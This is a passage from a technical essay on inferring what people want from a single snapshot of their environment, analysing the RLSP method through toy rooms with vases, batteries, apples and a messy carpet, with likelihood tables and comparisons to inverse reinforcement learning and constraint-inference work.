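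A deadline reduces the ambiguity too, because near the end there is little future reward left to confuse with the immediate reward. For a reward that doesn't change over time, Cao and colleagues show that the policy over a fixed horizon determines the reward up to a constant under three conditions. The person must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, her actions must vary enough in how much time they lead her to spend in each state, and the observer must already know what the final state is worth to her.

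None of these equivalences covers the confusion about batteries. In Shah and colleagues' room, Alice's full policy would distinguish the two explanations. If she disliked batteries, she would use both immediately, even in a fully charged train, whereas if she only wanted the train to run, she could wait until the charge was low. The snapshot contains a little of this evidence, which may be why Shah and colleagues write "nearly". One battery is still unused, but that wasn't enough to stop RLSP from inferring the dislike.

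### The reward that fits every state

The competing explanations so far have been plausible, but a robot that could consider any reward function would also have to consider one that scores the observed state s0 as 1 and every other state as 0. Someone with a strong enough preference of this kind would head for s0 and stay there, so the reward explains the observed state extremely well. A reward of the same form would explain any other state equally well. For example, a robot that found the vase broken would conclude that Alice wanted the pieces exactly where they were.

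Ordinary IRL has the same difficulty. Cao and colleagues point out that if a person has one best action in each state, an observer can explain her behaviour by giving that action any positive reward and all others zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proposes two remedies. The first penalises rewards that make unobserved actions look optimal, and the second prefers rewards that put the greatest distance between the observed people and a policy the designer knows is bad. The penalty makes sense with whole trajectories, but with a single snapshot it would probably push the robot back towards the degenerate reward, because almost everything is unobserved.

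RLSP avoids the problem through its features. In the battery room, if the number of batteries has weight w, then otherwise identical rooms with zero, one and two batteries score 0, w and 2w. The room with one battery can't outscore both of the others, whatever w is, so no choice of weights gives s0 a higher score than every other state.

This protection depends on the list of features. If the designer added a feature for "exactly one battery left", the robot could again explain the missing battery as Alice wanting exactly one left. A separate feature for every state would fully restore the degenerate reward. Much of what RLSP appears to learn from one state therefore comes from Shah and colleagues' choice of features.

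### Many summaries instead of one state

An observer may have more than a single snapshot but less than a full record of behaviour. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017) assume that the observer sees only a summary of each path and knows the rule that produced the summary. If the summary is just the last state, their likelihood has the same form as the one RLSP uses.

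Their motivating example is a commuter, also called Alice, who can travel to work by several routes with different scenery. An observer knows how long her commute took and wants to infer which scenery she likes. To test whether such inference is possible, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski simulated travellers who start at a random cell on the edge of a grid and walk to the centre. Randomly placed strips of two or three kinds of terrain cover parts of the grid, and each kind has its own penalty. The observer has the map, and for each of many journeys learns only the starting cell and the number of steps.

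This was enough to recover the penalties far better than random guessing. Exact calculation was feasible only on small grids, but two approximations that simulate journeys instead of listing them did about as well there and also worked on larger grids. In an example that Kangasrääsiö and Kaski present as representative, the summaries identified the ratio of the two penalties well but left their overall scale uncertain. This is probably because the traveller mostly has to choose between kinds of terrain, and only the small fixed deduction for each step ties the penalties to an absolute scale. The data determined both penalties accurately in another of their examples and neither in a third.

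The variety of journeys probably matters more than their number. Travellers from different edges face different mixtures of terrain, so the penalties rarely occur in the same combination twice. Ten batteries in the same train lack this variety, so they leave the split between a and b unchanged.

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski also applied the method to real people searching for an item in a drop-down menu, using only the time each search took. They estimated that the eyes rest on an item for about 260 milliseconds, but remained unsure how often users remember the menu's layout. Looking longer at each item slows a search and remembering the layout speeds it up, so the two can offset each other in the total time, much as a and b do in the battery room.

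Recording everything people do would avoid summaries altogether. Shah has compared RLSP with a hypothetical version of IRL that uses months or years of recorded behaviour from many people, and expects IRL to do significantly better, even if RLSP could look further into the past. Shah thinks RLSP's rewards might be safer to maximise because they tend to favour keeping the world as it is, although maximising either kind of reward outright would be a bad idea. The larger concern is that RLSP is more fragile, because slight errors in the dynamics, the features or the actions available to the person can cause large errors in the inferred reward. In the waste bin example, a robot whose model left out the bin would wrongly infer that Alice dislikes batteries.

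## The vase nobody walked near: valued or never reached

In the battery room, Alice handled the object whose value the robot was trying to infer. Shah and colleagues also built a room where the object is a vase and she never goes near it. She starts in the bottom left corner and walks to a black door, and her shortest path is far from the vase. The robot's path to the purple door runs straight through it. The robot's instructions again mention only the door, although Alice would mind a broken vase.

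RLSP gives broken vases a weight close to zero because Alice wouldn't have broken one on any reasonable walk from the corner to the black door, whatever she felt about vases. The robot then walks through the vase. With either change penalty, the robot avoids the vase, because neither penalty depends on where Alice walked. This is the only test room where RLSP does worse than the penalties.

The near-zero weight is a fair reading of the evidence. The damage comes when the robot acts as if a lack of evidence that Alice cares about the vase were evidence that she doesn't.

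### Forgetting where Alice started

The robot breaks the vase only if it knows where Alice started. When Shah and colleagues had the robot treat every starting state as equally likely, it did not break the vase. Alice might then have started at the purple door, where the shortest path to the black door runs through the vase. If so, the intact vase suggests that she took care to walk around it.

The uniform prior had milder effects elsewhere. In the first vase room and the train room, the penalty on broken vases shrank because many of the extra walks gave Alice no chance to break one. The penalty on broken trains grew slightly, perhaps because some of those walks start closer to the track. In another room, the robot finds two apples in a basket and has to work out that Alice wants more. The weight on apples in baskets shrank there, since one or both might have been in the basket before she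 came, but the robot still picked apples.

In the battery room, RLSP assigned a very small positive reward to a train that is losing charge. The timing in that room means Alice must have inserted the battery two steps before the end, so if the train started with very little charge, she let it stop when she could have recharged it sooner. The robot still delivered the remaining battery.

Most of these shifts have the same cause. When RLSP is given the starting state, the evidence about each object depends on how much opportunity Alice actually had to affect it. Under the uniform prior, it depends instead on her average opportunity across all the places she might have started, so the evidence becomes somewhat weaker for objects she passed and somewhat stronger for objects she missed. Shah and colleagues conclude that RLSP is robust to this prior and that designers need not be very careful about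 it. This holds for four of the rooms, but in the far-away-vase room, whether the vase survives depends entirely on the prior.

The evidence probably doesn't justify sparing the vase. Alice started in the corner, and a robot that knows this breaks the vase, while one that doesn't know spares it. Shah and colleagues attribute the breakage to overfitting, as they did the spurious carpet weight. That explanation is less convincing here, because the robot that breaks the vase has correctly found that none of Alice's likely walks involves it. The other robot spares the vase because its prior allows for the possibility that Alice walked past it, which she hadn't.

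If a robot has no information about where Alice started, the assumption may be reasonable, and an intact vase is then evidence, though there is a limit to how strong that evidence can be.

### A ceiling on the evidence

Let q be the probability that an Alice who is indifferent to the vase never comes near it. If she stays away, the vase survives. The likelihood of an intact vase under indifference is therefore at least q, however many chances she would have had otherwise. Under any other preference the likelihood is at most 1, so

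P(intact | she cares) / P(intact | she is indifferent) ≤ 1/q

If q is one half, an intact vase favours care over indifference by at most 2 to 1, however long Alice has lived in the house. If only one possible walk in ten passes the vase, q is 0.9 and the limit is 1.11 to 1.

The evidence usually falls short of the limit. Suppose q is the same whether or not Alice cares, and she gets k chances to break the vase if she comes near. In the repeated-choice model, with β = 1 and c = 0 as before, the vase survives with probability q + (1 − q)σ(v)ᵏ. The table compares a caring Alice (v = 2) with an indifferent one.

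| Chances if she came near (k) | She certainly came near (q = 0) | Even odds that she did (q = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 1.51 |
| 20 | about 83,000 | 1.08 |
| 100 | about 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.00 |

If the odds are even that the person ever went near the vase, the evidence that she values it peaks at about 1.5 to 1, then fades as the number of chances to break it grows. Someone with v = 2 still breaks the vase about one time in eight, so she would almost certainly have broken it in a hundred chances. If it is whole after that long, the best explanation is that she never went there, which is equally likely whether or not she cares about it. The evidence gets close to its limit of 2 to 1 only for someone who practically never breaks vases.

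The uniform prior probably gives only weak evidence in the far-away-vase room too. That may still be enough, because Shah and colleagues tuned the weight of the robot's instructions relative to the other part of its reward for every method, and even a small penalty sends the robot around a vase if the detour is short enough. But the same prior would protect an old newspaper in the vase's place just as much, if the features included damage to newspapers. It would barely protect a vase in an alcove that no shortest path crosses, so a robot sent to sweep the alcove could still break it.

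### Out of reach, out of the way or underfoot

The limit 1/q depends on how likely Alice was to come near the vase, but what she would have gained by breaking it also matters. Suppose an indifferent Alice would gain g units of reward from breaking it, where g is negative if she would lose reward. In the repeated-choice model g is −c, so she leaves the vase alone with probability 1/(1 + eᵍ). If the vase survives one chance to break it, that can therefore favour care over indifference by a factor of at most 1 + eᵍ.

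| Where the vase is | Gain from breaking it (g) | Upper limit for any v, one chance | Caring (v = 2) against indifference, one chance | The same, ten chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed behind a wall | no choice to make | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five units out of her way | −5 | 1.007 | 1.006 | 1.06 |
| Beside her path | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 288 |
| On a shortcut worth three units | +3 | 21 | 5.7 | about 34 million |

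Alice provides as much evidence by passing up one chance to break a vase beside her path as by passing up the five-unit detour about a hundred times.

If Alice wanted the out-of-the-way vase broken badly enough (v = −10), she would make the detour and break it 99 per cent of the time. Finding it intact therefore favours indifference over that wish by about 150 to 1. But it gives the robot almost no evidence about whether she is indifferent to the vase or cares about it, which is what the robot needs to know.

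The sealed vase provides no evidence at all of whether Alice cares about it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that even an observer who knows the full distribution of a person's trajectories cannot determine her rewards in situations that her optimal behaviour has no chance of visiting, and a single state can't reveal more than that distribution. The theorem assumes noisy choosers like the Boltzmann-rational Alice, who gives every available action some probability. All such people leave the same situations unvisited whatever they want, and with a finite list of actions, these are the situations that no sequence of actions can reach. A perfectly rational Alice would never make a pointless detour, so the out-of-the-way vase would also provide no evidence of whether she cared about it or was indifferent.

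When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the theorem implies that the same changes to the weights leave behaviour unchanged whatever the person wants. A designer who knows the dynamics, the horizon and the possible starting states could therefore find these changes before the robot sees the room, for example by simulating someone who acts at random.

Evidence about one object can apply to another if they share a feature. If a single feature counts all broken vases, an intact vase in Alice's hallway is also evidence against breaking one behind a wall. A second vase on Alice's path would probably have saved the far-away one. But this depends on the designer's assumption that she cares equally about both, which we can't check from the state for the vase she can't reach.

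### Options she never had

Unreachable states cause more trouble if a robot treats the observed state as something Alice chose. Jeon and colleagues treat it that way, but they score each state by the trajectories that lead to it. An unreachable state has no such trajectories, so it gets no score. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) solves this problem by counting only the states the person could have reached in T steps.

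Without that restriction, a designer might score unreachable states by their features alone and so count them as options Alice rejected. Suppose ten intact vases stand in a glass case she cannot open. If the robot treats each vase as a choice she made between whole and broken, it computes odds of 288 to 1 for care (v = 2) over indifference, as if she had spared one vase ten times. If the vases were already broken when she moved in, the robot would infer just as strongly that she prefers them broken.

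Restricting the options to reachable states still leaves a problem with the far-away vase. The formula of Jeon and colleagues counts each final state once, however unlikely the route to it. It therefore treats a broken far-away vase as something Alice turned down, and with a long horizon, seeing the vase intact could favour the hypothesis that she cares about vases by nearly 2 to 1. RLSP multiplies the probabilities of the individual steps, so it accounts for how few people would have made the detour.

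Freedman and colleagues studied what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's options. In their example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper pack concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

They tested such mistakes in four grid worlds containing lava. A simulated person picked the best route from a limited set, and the robot inferred her rewards while assuming she had chosen from a different set. They measured regret, which is how much less true reward the robot got than a robot that knew her real options. Reaching the goal is worth 2.

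| The robot's mistake | Mean regret | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|
| It adds routes she didn't have, but the best route was open to her | −0.04 | not given |
| It adds routes she didn't have, including the best one | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| It adds the best route, which she didn't have, and omits some that she did | 2.06 | 24.7 |

Median regret was zero in every case, so the averages reflect a few very bad outcomes. The worst errors occur when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's assumed set. The robot then infers the opposite of her preferences, for example that she likes lava and long routes.

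This can easily happen with things people cannot change. Freedman and colleagues note that if the person had more than one option and the robot only adds to them, the robot's set must still contain something worse than her choice. Someone who can't repair her cracked ceiling had only one option. If the robot assumes she could also have had a smooth ceiling, the cracked one becomes the worst in the set, and the robot infers that she likes cracks. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large set of assumed options, based on experiments with randomly drawn routes. That seems risky for inference from a single state, unless the designer first removes whatever the person could not have reached.

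People also overlook options that are physically open to them. In another of the experiments, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal would have suited her better. The robot assumed that she had rejected this route, and its regret was 0.67. Similarly, if it never occurred to Alice to go into the attic, we can infer little about her preferences from the objects there.

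### Quasars and oxygen

Nobody can change a quasar, so the night sky contains no evidence of what people want quasars to be like. One reply is that people have no strong preferences about quasars anyway, though they might object if someone proposed to remove them.

That reply doesn't work for oxygen, which people clearly want and which RLSP would also miss. Shah and colleagues think this matters little for household robots but could become important for more capable systems. The atmosphere could also mislead a robot because human activity has raised the level of carbon dioxide. A robot with no features for the heating and transport behind the rise might conclude that people wanted more carbon dioxide.

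A better reply is that evolution adapted people to their environment, as Marklund and colleagues note. This justifies a prior against disturbing conditions that were stable while humans evolved, but the prior does not distinguish what people need from what they tolerate. For example, argon has made up nearly 1 per cent of the air throughout human evolution, yet nobody needs to breathe it. The prior also does not help with the far-away vase, because people did not evolve to depend on vases.

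### Forbidden or merely unattractive

Researchers who infer constraints from demonstrations face the same ambiguity, even though they have much richer data. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, an algorithm takes whole trajectories of a person who obeys an unknown rule, and usually her goal as well, and infers which states or actions the rule forbids. A place she never visited may be forbidden, or it may just not have been worth visiting.

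*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) describes earlier work that treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe. An experiment by a different Shah shows how inferring too much from unvisited places can go wrong. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 walks across a six-by-six grid, half by walkers who like grass and half by walkers who like rocks. Water was off limits to both. Their algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked ordinary tiles that nobody had happened to cross.

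Maximizing the likelihood favors this mistake, because forbidding an unvisited tile removes routes the walkers could have taken and so makes the routes they did take more probable. For fixed preferences, another such prohibition can never worsen the fit, just as a higher value for the intact vase never did. The algorithm stops adding constraints only because each new one must improve the fit by more than a preset amount.

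Different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so the field looks for the smallest set that makes them likely, according to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026). Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, offer a sharper criterion. If a person who takes the most efficient route allowed passes up a more efficient one, that route must break a rule somewhere. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the corresponding condition for single actions, which is that an action the expert never takes counts as a violation only if it would have earned more reward than the action she took. Otherwise the learner infers nothing from its absence.

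This condition separates the two vase rooms. In the first, Alice's detour needs an explanation because walking through the vase would have shortened her walk. Her path in the far-away-vase room needs none, since going through the vase would have made it longer.

Even when a rule does affect someone's route, the learner may discover only part of it. Chou and colleagues prove that only a thin outer layer of a forbidden region can be learned with certainty. A shortcut through the middle also crosses the forbidden edge, so the learner can't tell whether the middle is forbidden too.

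Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use the same idea in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, which needs no examples of unsafe behaviour. Their method learns the dynamics from safe demonstrations, generates nearby alternatives that would have earned more reward, and treats these as violations. In simulated robot control tasks, it recovered constraints better than existing methods that learn from fixed data. It also uses a standard optimality condition that gives each constraint a multiplier, which measures how much the person would gain if the constraint were slightly looser. The multiplier is zero wherever the constraint has no effect on her path, so her behaviour shows no sign of a rule she never came up against.

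Demonstrations of several tasks help because different errands take people to different places. They provide real variety, which the uniform prior over starting states only assumes.

To judge what a feature in a single snapshot reveals about Alice's preferences, a robot can ask how often she could have changed it and what she would have gained by doing so. An intact vase in a narrow hallway is informative because she passes it several times a day and would save a little trouble each time by not steering around it. An heirloom in the attic reveals little, since she may go up there once a year and would gain nothing by breaking it. If the estimate for the heirloom is close to zero, the robot has not learned whether she values it and should ask her before throwing it away.

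The question about gain is harder to answer from a snapshot than from demonstrations. In constraint inference, someone usually tells the learner the person's goal. The robot in Alice's house has to infer her errands from the same snapshot, so if it is wrong about where she was going, it will also be wrong about what she was avoiding.

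## Two apples in a basket: how the assumed length of the past changes the answer

To infer what Alice did from a single state, the robot also needs to know how long she has been acting. This matters most in the apple room of Shah and colleagues, which contains three trees that grow apples and a basket for collecting them. The basket was empty when Alice began, and the robot finds two apples in it. The robot has no instructions (its specified reward is zero everywhere), so it has to learn the whole task from the observed state. The features are the number of apples in baskets, the number on trees, whether the robot is carrying an apple, and each location.

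RLSP infers a positive weight on apples in baskets, a negative weight on apples on trees and a small positive weight on carrying an apple. The last two are spurious. They probably arise because RLSP splits credit among related features, as it did when it inferred a negative weight on batteries: every apple that reaches the basket has left a tree and passed through Alice's hands. The robot still harvests apples, as Alice would like, which it doesn't do under either change penalty. Under the deviation baseline, for example, its reward can never rise above zero, so it does nothing.

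### Assuming the wrong horizon

In these runs, Shah and colleagues gave RLSP the correct T. They then gave it wrong values and measured how much true reward the robot earned. They kept the robot's own time to act fixed so that only the inferred reward varied. They also used the uniform prior over starting states, because a known starting state often contradicts a wrong T. For example, if the basket is known to start empty and Alice needs a dozen steps to put two apples in it, setting T to three gives the observed state zero probability under any reward weights.

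RLSP performed worse when the assumed T was too short. When T was too long, it still correctly inferred what the robot should not do, such as break the vase, but it became worse at inferring that Alice wanted apples and did worse in the battery room.

Shah and colleagues conclude that T has to be set appropriately, but that performance "degrades gracefully" towards that of a robot that only follows its instructions. But Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, call RLSP "highly sensitive" to T. Both can be right, because the inferred reward may change a lot while the harm stays limited. How reassuring that limit is depends on the instructions. The apple room has none, so a robot that falls back on them has no reason to harvest anything.

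### Eager, indifferent or reluctant

A variant of the repeated-choice model shows why a longer past affects apples and vases so differently. Suppose the basket starts empty and Alice has n separate chances to pick an apple. At each chance she picks one with probability σ(u), where u is the value of an apple in the basket minus the effort of getting it there. The best-fitting u makes the expected number of apples, nσ(u), equal to two:

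u = ln(2/(n − 2))

The table compares this estimate with the one for a vase that survived the same number of chances (with c = 0, as before).

| Assumed chances (n) | Two apples, best-fitting u | Two apples, standard normal prior | Unbroken vase, standard normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no finite value | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.04 |
| 10 | −1.39 | −0.90 | 1.63 |
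| 100 | −3.89 | −2.95 | 3.36 |

The two apples suggest that Alice is eager to pick if she had three chances, indifferent if she had four and reluctant if she had ten. Each chance we add to her past is another time she left the apples alone and spared the vase. If we compare an eager Alice (u = 1) with a reluctant one (u = −1), each apple she picked multiplies the odds that she is eager by e, or about 2.7, and each chance she passed up divides them by e. If she had ten chances, she passed up eight, and the evidence favours reluctance by 403 to 1.

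Alice may be reluctant in this sense and still value apples. If picking one takes two units of effort, the estimate for ten chances implies that an apple is worth 0.61 to her, which is positive but usually not enough to justify the effort. RLSP's reward has no term for effort, so it can represent her reluctance only as a low value for apples.

The effect of assuming a long horizon depends on whether Alice could have gone further, not on whether we are learning what to do or what to avoid. If the basket has room for only two apples, so that she stops when it is full, a longer past makes the evidence fade instead of reversing it. After two chances, a full basket favours the eager Alice over the reluctant one by 7.4 to 1. After ten chances the odds are only 1.26 to 1, and after a hundred they are practically even, because almost anyone will have filled such a small basket by then.

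Overestimating T also causes errors in the vase rooms. If Alice had ten chances to break the vase and the robot assumes a hundred, it values the vase at 3.36 instead of 1.63 and will accept a detour about twice as large to protect it. This mistake is fairly minor and makes the robot more cautious than it needs to be.

### A past too short to be informative

Shah and colleagues explain the failure at short horizons by noting that one or two actions could serve many different goals. A step towards an apple tree may also be a step towards the door behind it. Even a robot that knew exactly which steps Alice took would learn little from them.

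The uniform prior over starting states makes this worse. Under it, the basket could have started with zero, one or two apples, but no more, because apples don't leave it. If Alice had two chances to pick, she must have picked two apples, one or none, respectively. With p = σ(u), the probabilities of these cases are p², 2p(1 − p) and (1 − p)², which add up to 1 whatever u is. The likelihood is therefore the same for every u, and the robot learns nothing about u from the number of apples.

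With more than two chances, the same sum is the probability of at most two picks, which is highest for someone who never picks apples. In this simple model, the number of apples is therefore evidence against wanting them. In the full apple room, RLSP still inferred a positive weight with the uniform prior and the correct horizon, presumably because the trees and Alice's position also showed signs of recent picking.

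A robot that is merely uncertain about the reward does little harm beyond what its instructions already permit. Shah and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their grid worlds. In real life, people make long plans with many stages, and a robot that assumes too short a past sees only part of the plan. It might then infer a bad reward instead of remaining uncertain, especially if its prior is uninformative, though Shah and colleagues did not test this.

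### The battery inserted at the 98th step

With T = 100, the method fails in the battery room for another reason. A battery lasts ten steps, and Alice must have inserted a new one two steps before the end. This makes sense if the past was ten steps long, since the train might have started with eight steps of charge and Alice replaced the battery just as it ran out. But if the past was 100 steps long, she must have waited until the 98th step, leaving the train standing still for nearly 90 steps while the batteries lay unused.

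No reward function explains this well. Someone who wanted the train to run would have recharged it much earlier, and someone who disliked batteries would have used both immediately. An indifferent person wandering about the room might have used one at any time, so using it at the 98th step would be a coincidence. RLSP returns the best-fitting weights even when no weights fit well, and the robot's performance drops.

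A poor fit can be a sign that an assumption is wrong. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could look for cases where a person's choice seems unrealistic given the options it assumes she had, and then check those options with her. A wrong T can be treated as an error of this kind, because T determines which states Alice could have reached. The check might catch the error in the battery room, but probably not in the apple room, where two apples in 100 steps can be explained by Alice not wanting apples much.

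### A house full of moving boxes

In RLSP, T is the length of Alice's past and also determines how far ahead she plans. RLSP sets the value of everything after the observed state to zero, so Alice plans T steps ahead at the start and fewer as the observation approaches. This means her modeled plan ends when the robot arrives, which is wrong even if the robot knows exactly how long the past was.

Shah gives the example of a robot that arrives the day before Alice moves house, when her living room is full of moving boxes. Because the model ignores what she will do the next day, the robot might infer that she wants a living room full of boxes.

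Suppose each packed box will be worth three units to Alice in the new house and takes one unit of effort to pack. With β = 1, she packs a box at each opportunity with probability σ(3 − 1), or 88 per cent. If her plan ended today, she would pack this often only if a packed box in the living room were itself worth three units, so the robot attributes the entire benefit of the move to the boxes. This mistake would do no harm while the robot helps her pack, but after the move it would give the robot a reason to stop her from unpacking.

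Shah has acknowledged that there was no good reason to use a finite horizon for Alice. The team took the assumption from maximum causal entropy IRL, where it is much more reasonable because that method learns from demonstrations. They noticed the mistake when the project was nearly finished, and they kept the finite version because it worked well enough and redoing everything would have been a lot of work.

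In an infinite-horizon model, Alice would also consider the rewards she expects after the robot arrives. The equations for Q and V stay the same, except that a discount factor γ below 1 multiplies the future value and keeps the total finite. Q and V no longer depend on the step, so Alice doesn't behave differently just because an observation is coming. The robot could explain the boxes by Alice's move to a new house, if its dynamics include the move and its features include something she wants there. It would still need to know how long she had been acting, but that would now be separate from how far ahead she plans.

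But the designer has to choose γ. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in γ can lead to a badly wrong reward, and their result covers the model of behaviour that RLSP uses. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where opposite rewards are 1 apart. The observer cannot guarantee that the inferred reward is within 0.5 of the true one, however small the error in γ is, and two rewards 0.5 apart are nearly unrelated.

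The reason is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and leaves behaviour unchanged only for someone who discounts by the same γ. If the term uses 0.99 and the person's discount factor is 0.98, a bonus of 0.01 × Φ(s′) is left over. Φ can be as large as we like, and at Φ(s′) = 1,000 the bonus is ten units. But this is a worst case over all possible rewards, and a short list of features like RLSP's would exclude most of these terms. The theorem is a good reason to test several values of γ, but it doesn't show that RLSP would fail with a slightly wrong one.

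Chandra and colleagues avoid both assumptions in a narrower setting, where a person is heading for one unknown goal. They consider pasts of every length, tracing them backwards from the observed state. At each step, a weighted coin toss determines whether to stop, and a correction to the weights keeps the estimate unbiased. They assume the snapshot is equally likely to fall at any point on the person's path, so each state on a 40-step path gets a quarter of the probability of each state on a ten-step path.

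In the apple room, this approach would let the robot consider that it interrupted Alice before she had finished filling the basket. It is harder to apply to vases, because keeping a vase intact is not a goal that she reaches and then stops pursuing.

### Estimating the length of the past

The robot could also treat T as unknown and infer it together with the reward. For the two apples, maximum likelihood gives a useless answer. The best fit is n = 2 with an infinitely large u, because someone who has exactly two chances and always picks is certain to end up with two apples. Longer pasts are hard to tell apart from this observation. The probability of two apples is 0.30 if Alice had ten chances and picked 20 per cent of the time, and 0.27 if she had a hundred and picked 2 per cent of the time.

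Statisticians know this as the problem of estimating both parameters of a binomial distribution, the number of trials n and the success probability p. *Posterior analysis of n in the binomial (n,p) problem* (2018) studies it for microscopy, where n is an unknown number of fluorescent markers. When n is large and p is small, only their product can be estimated, so reasonable estimates of each require further information about n and p.

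A prior can provide that information, but much of the answer will then depend on the prior. If every picking rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely in advance, the probability of exactly two apples is 1/(n + 1) for any n of at least two. The observation then favours three chances over a hundred by about 25 to 1. It favours the shorter past largely because of the assumption that people who rarely pick apples are uncommon.

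Researchers have had more success using demonstrations to infer both people's rewards and how far ahead they plan. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study several experts who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. More reward functions fit the demonstrations when these factors are unknown. But with more than two experts, they found that only a small set of discount factors was compatible with any reward function, so in many applications both the discount factors and the reward function can be identified.

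*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) chooses the planning horizon by cross-validation, fitting the reward to some of the demonstrations and testing it on the rest. A horizon shorter than the true one often works better when data are scarce, because it allows fewer distinct policies and so reduces overfitting. This is compatible with RLSP's poor results at short horizons, because a smaller T in RLSP also cuts off part of Alice's past, whereas Xu and colleagues shorten only the planning and keep the demonstrations the same.

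Neither approach is easy to apply to a single observed state, because the robot has only one person to learn from and cannot hold back part of the state for testing. Lindner and colleagues later increased T gradually during training, but the designer still has to choose its final value.

Outside evidence is probably a better source. The date on Alice's lease would show when she arrived. The robot can also use anything that changes at a known rate regardless of what she wants, because the likelihood of such a feature depends on T but not on θ. For example, the robot could estimate T from the height of a seedling on the windowsill if it knows how fast the seedling grows and how tall it was at the start. Dust is less useful because it shows only how long ago someone last dusted. The toy train is even less useful because it returns to the same place on every lap.

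The repeated-choice model depends on how many chances people had, though, and time is only a proxy for that. Wear may be a more direct measure. A worn strip of carpet beside the vase shows that people have walked past it many times, whether over a month or a decade.

The estimate of the past's length doesn't have to be exact if the past is long. Two apples from eight chances give a u of −1.10 and two from twelve give −1.61, so Alice is reluctant either way. Small errors matter much more if she arrived recently, because u changes sign between three chances (0.69) and five (−0.41). A robot that finds two apples on her first day in the house would need an almost exact count of her trips to the trees to know whether she wants more.

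## The messy room: wanted or too costly to change

When Alice leaves most of the apples on the trees, she may not want them much, or she may not think they're worth the work of picking. The same doubt applies to anything a person leaves as it is. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. It would be hard to infer from the mess how clean he would ideally like the room. They also write that a robot has to separate what a person couldn't control from what she designed. Bob's mess is neither, since he could have cleaned it up but didn't make it on purpose.

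The difference matters because having the robot tidy would be little or no burden to Bob. The robot should leave the room alone if Bob likes it as it is, but if he just lacks the time to tidy, doing it for him may be the most useful thing the robot could do.

### Ten chances to remove a stain

In the repeated-choice model, a feature survives k chances to change it with probability σ(β(v + c))ᵏ, where v is the value of leaving it alone and c is the effort of changing it. For a given β and k, this probability depends only on the sum of v and c. If Bob has had ten chances to remove a stain from his carpet and β = 1, for example, the stain survives with probability σ(v + c)¹⁰.

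| What Bob thinks of the stain | Survival if cleaning costs 5 | Survival if cleaning costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| He likes it (v = 3) | 0.997 | 0.74 |
| He is indifferent (v = 0) | 0.935 | 0.009 |
| He dislikes it (v = −3) | 0.28 | practically 0 |

The same stained carpet favours the view that Bob likes the stain over the view that he is indifferent to it by only 1.07 to 1 if cleaning is hard work, but by 85 to 1 if cleaning is easy. The robot can't even tell a Bob who likes the stain and could easily remove it (v = 3, c = 0.5) from one who dislikes it and faces a big job (v = −1.5, c = 5), because v + c is 3.5 for both.

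The robot can still infer a limit on how much Bob dislikes the stain. The stain's chance of surviving falls below 5 per cent when v + c is less than about 1.05. If cleaning costs 5, the robot can therefore rule out, at that level, any dislike stronger than about four units. If cleaning costs 0.5, it can rule out dislike, indifference and any liking weaker than about 0.55. Persistence is evidence that someone wants a thing only if the thing was easy to change; otherwise it puts an upper limit on how much they dislike it.

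More chances tighten the limit slowly. After a hundred, the robot could rule out a dislike stronger than 1.5 at the higher cost, and after a thousand it would conclude that Bob likes the stain. I would not trust that last conclusion, because the model treats every chance as a new decision, and someone who has stopped noticing a stain doesn't decide about it a thousand times. The limit also depends on the assumed cost, c. If the robot assumes 5 and the true cost is 7, its limit on v is off by exactly two units, no matter how many chances it counts.

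Ignoring effort is worse. With a standard normal prior on v, a robot that sets the effort of cleaning, c, to zero treats the stain like the vase that survived ten chances and values it at 1.63. A robot that knows c is 5 values the stain at 0.06.

### Being busy and having a bad back

The reward that Shah and colleagues use in RLSP does not depend on the person's actions, so scrubbing the carpet and sitting beside it get the same reward unless some feature distinguishes them. Effort matters only through the time it takes. If each step at his desk is worth one unit to Bob and cleaning takes five steps, he gives up five units by cleaning. If a clean room is worth half a unit per step, it takes ten more steps to make up the loss. RLSP can thus represent a person who is too busy to clean, as long as its features include whatever keeps him busy, but it can't represent one who avoids cleaning because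 of a bad back.

A designer could add a feature for scrubbing, with a negative weight to represent the effort. But RLSP would have to infer that weight from the same carpet it uses to infer how Bob feels about the stain. With standard normal priors on both v, his liking for the stain, and c, the effort of scrubbing, the ten chances give an estimate of 1.06 for each. This is the same even split as between the running train and the dislike of batteries, and it attributes half of Bob's neglect to fondness for the stain. If the designer instead centres the prior for c on 5, because scrubbing carpets is known to be hard work, the estimate of v drops back to 0.06. The extra feature makes the right explanation possible, but the knowledge that favours it has to come from the designer, not from the state of the room.

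The algorithm can also give an effort feature the wrong sign, as it did for carrying an apple in the apple room. When things got done in a room, the pasts that could have produced it involve a lot of work, so the algorithm can wrongly infer that the person enjoys the work.

### The dusty vase

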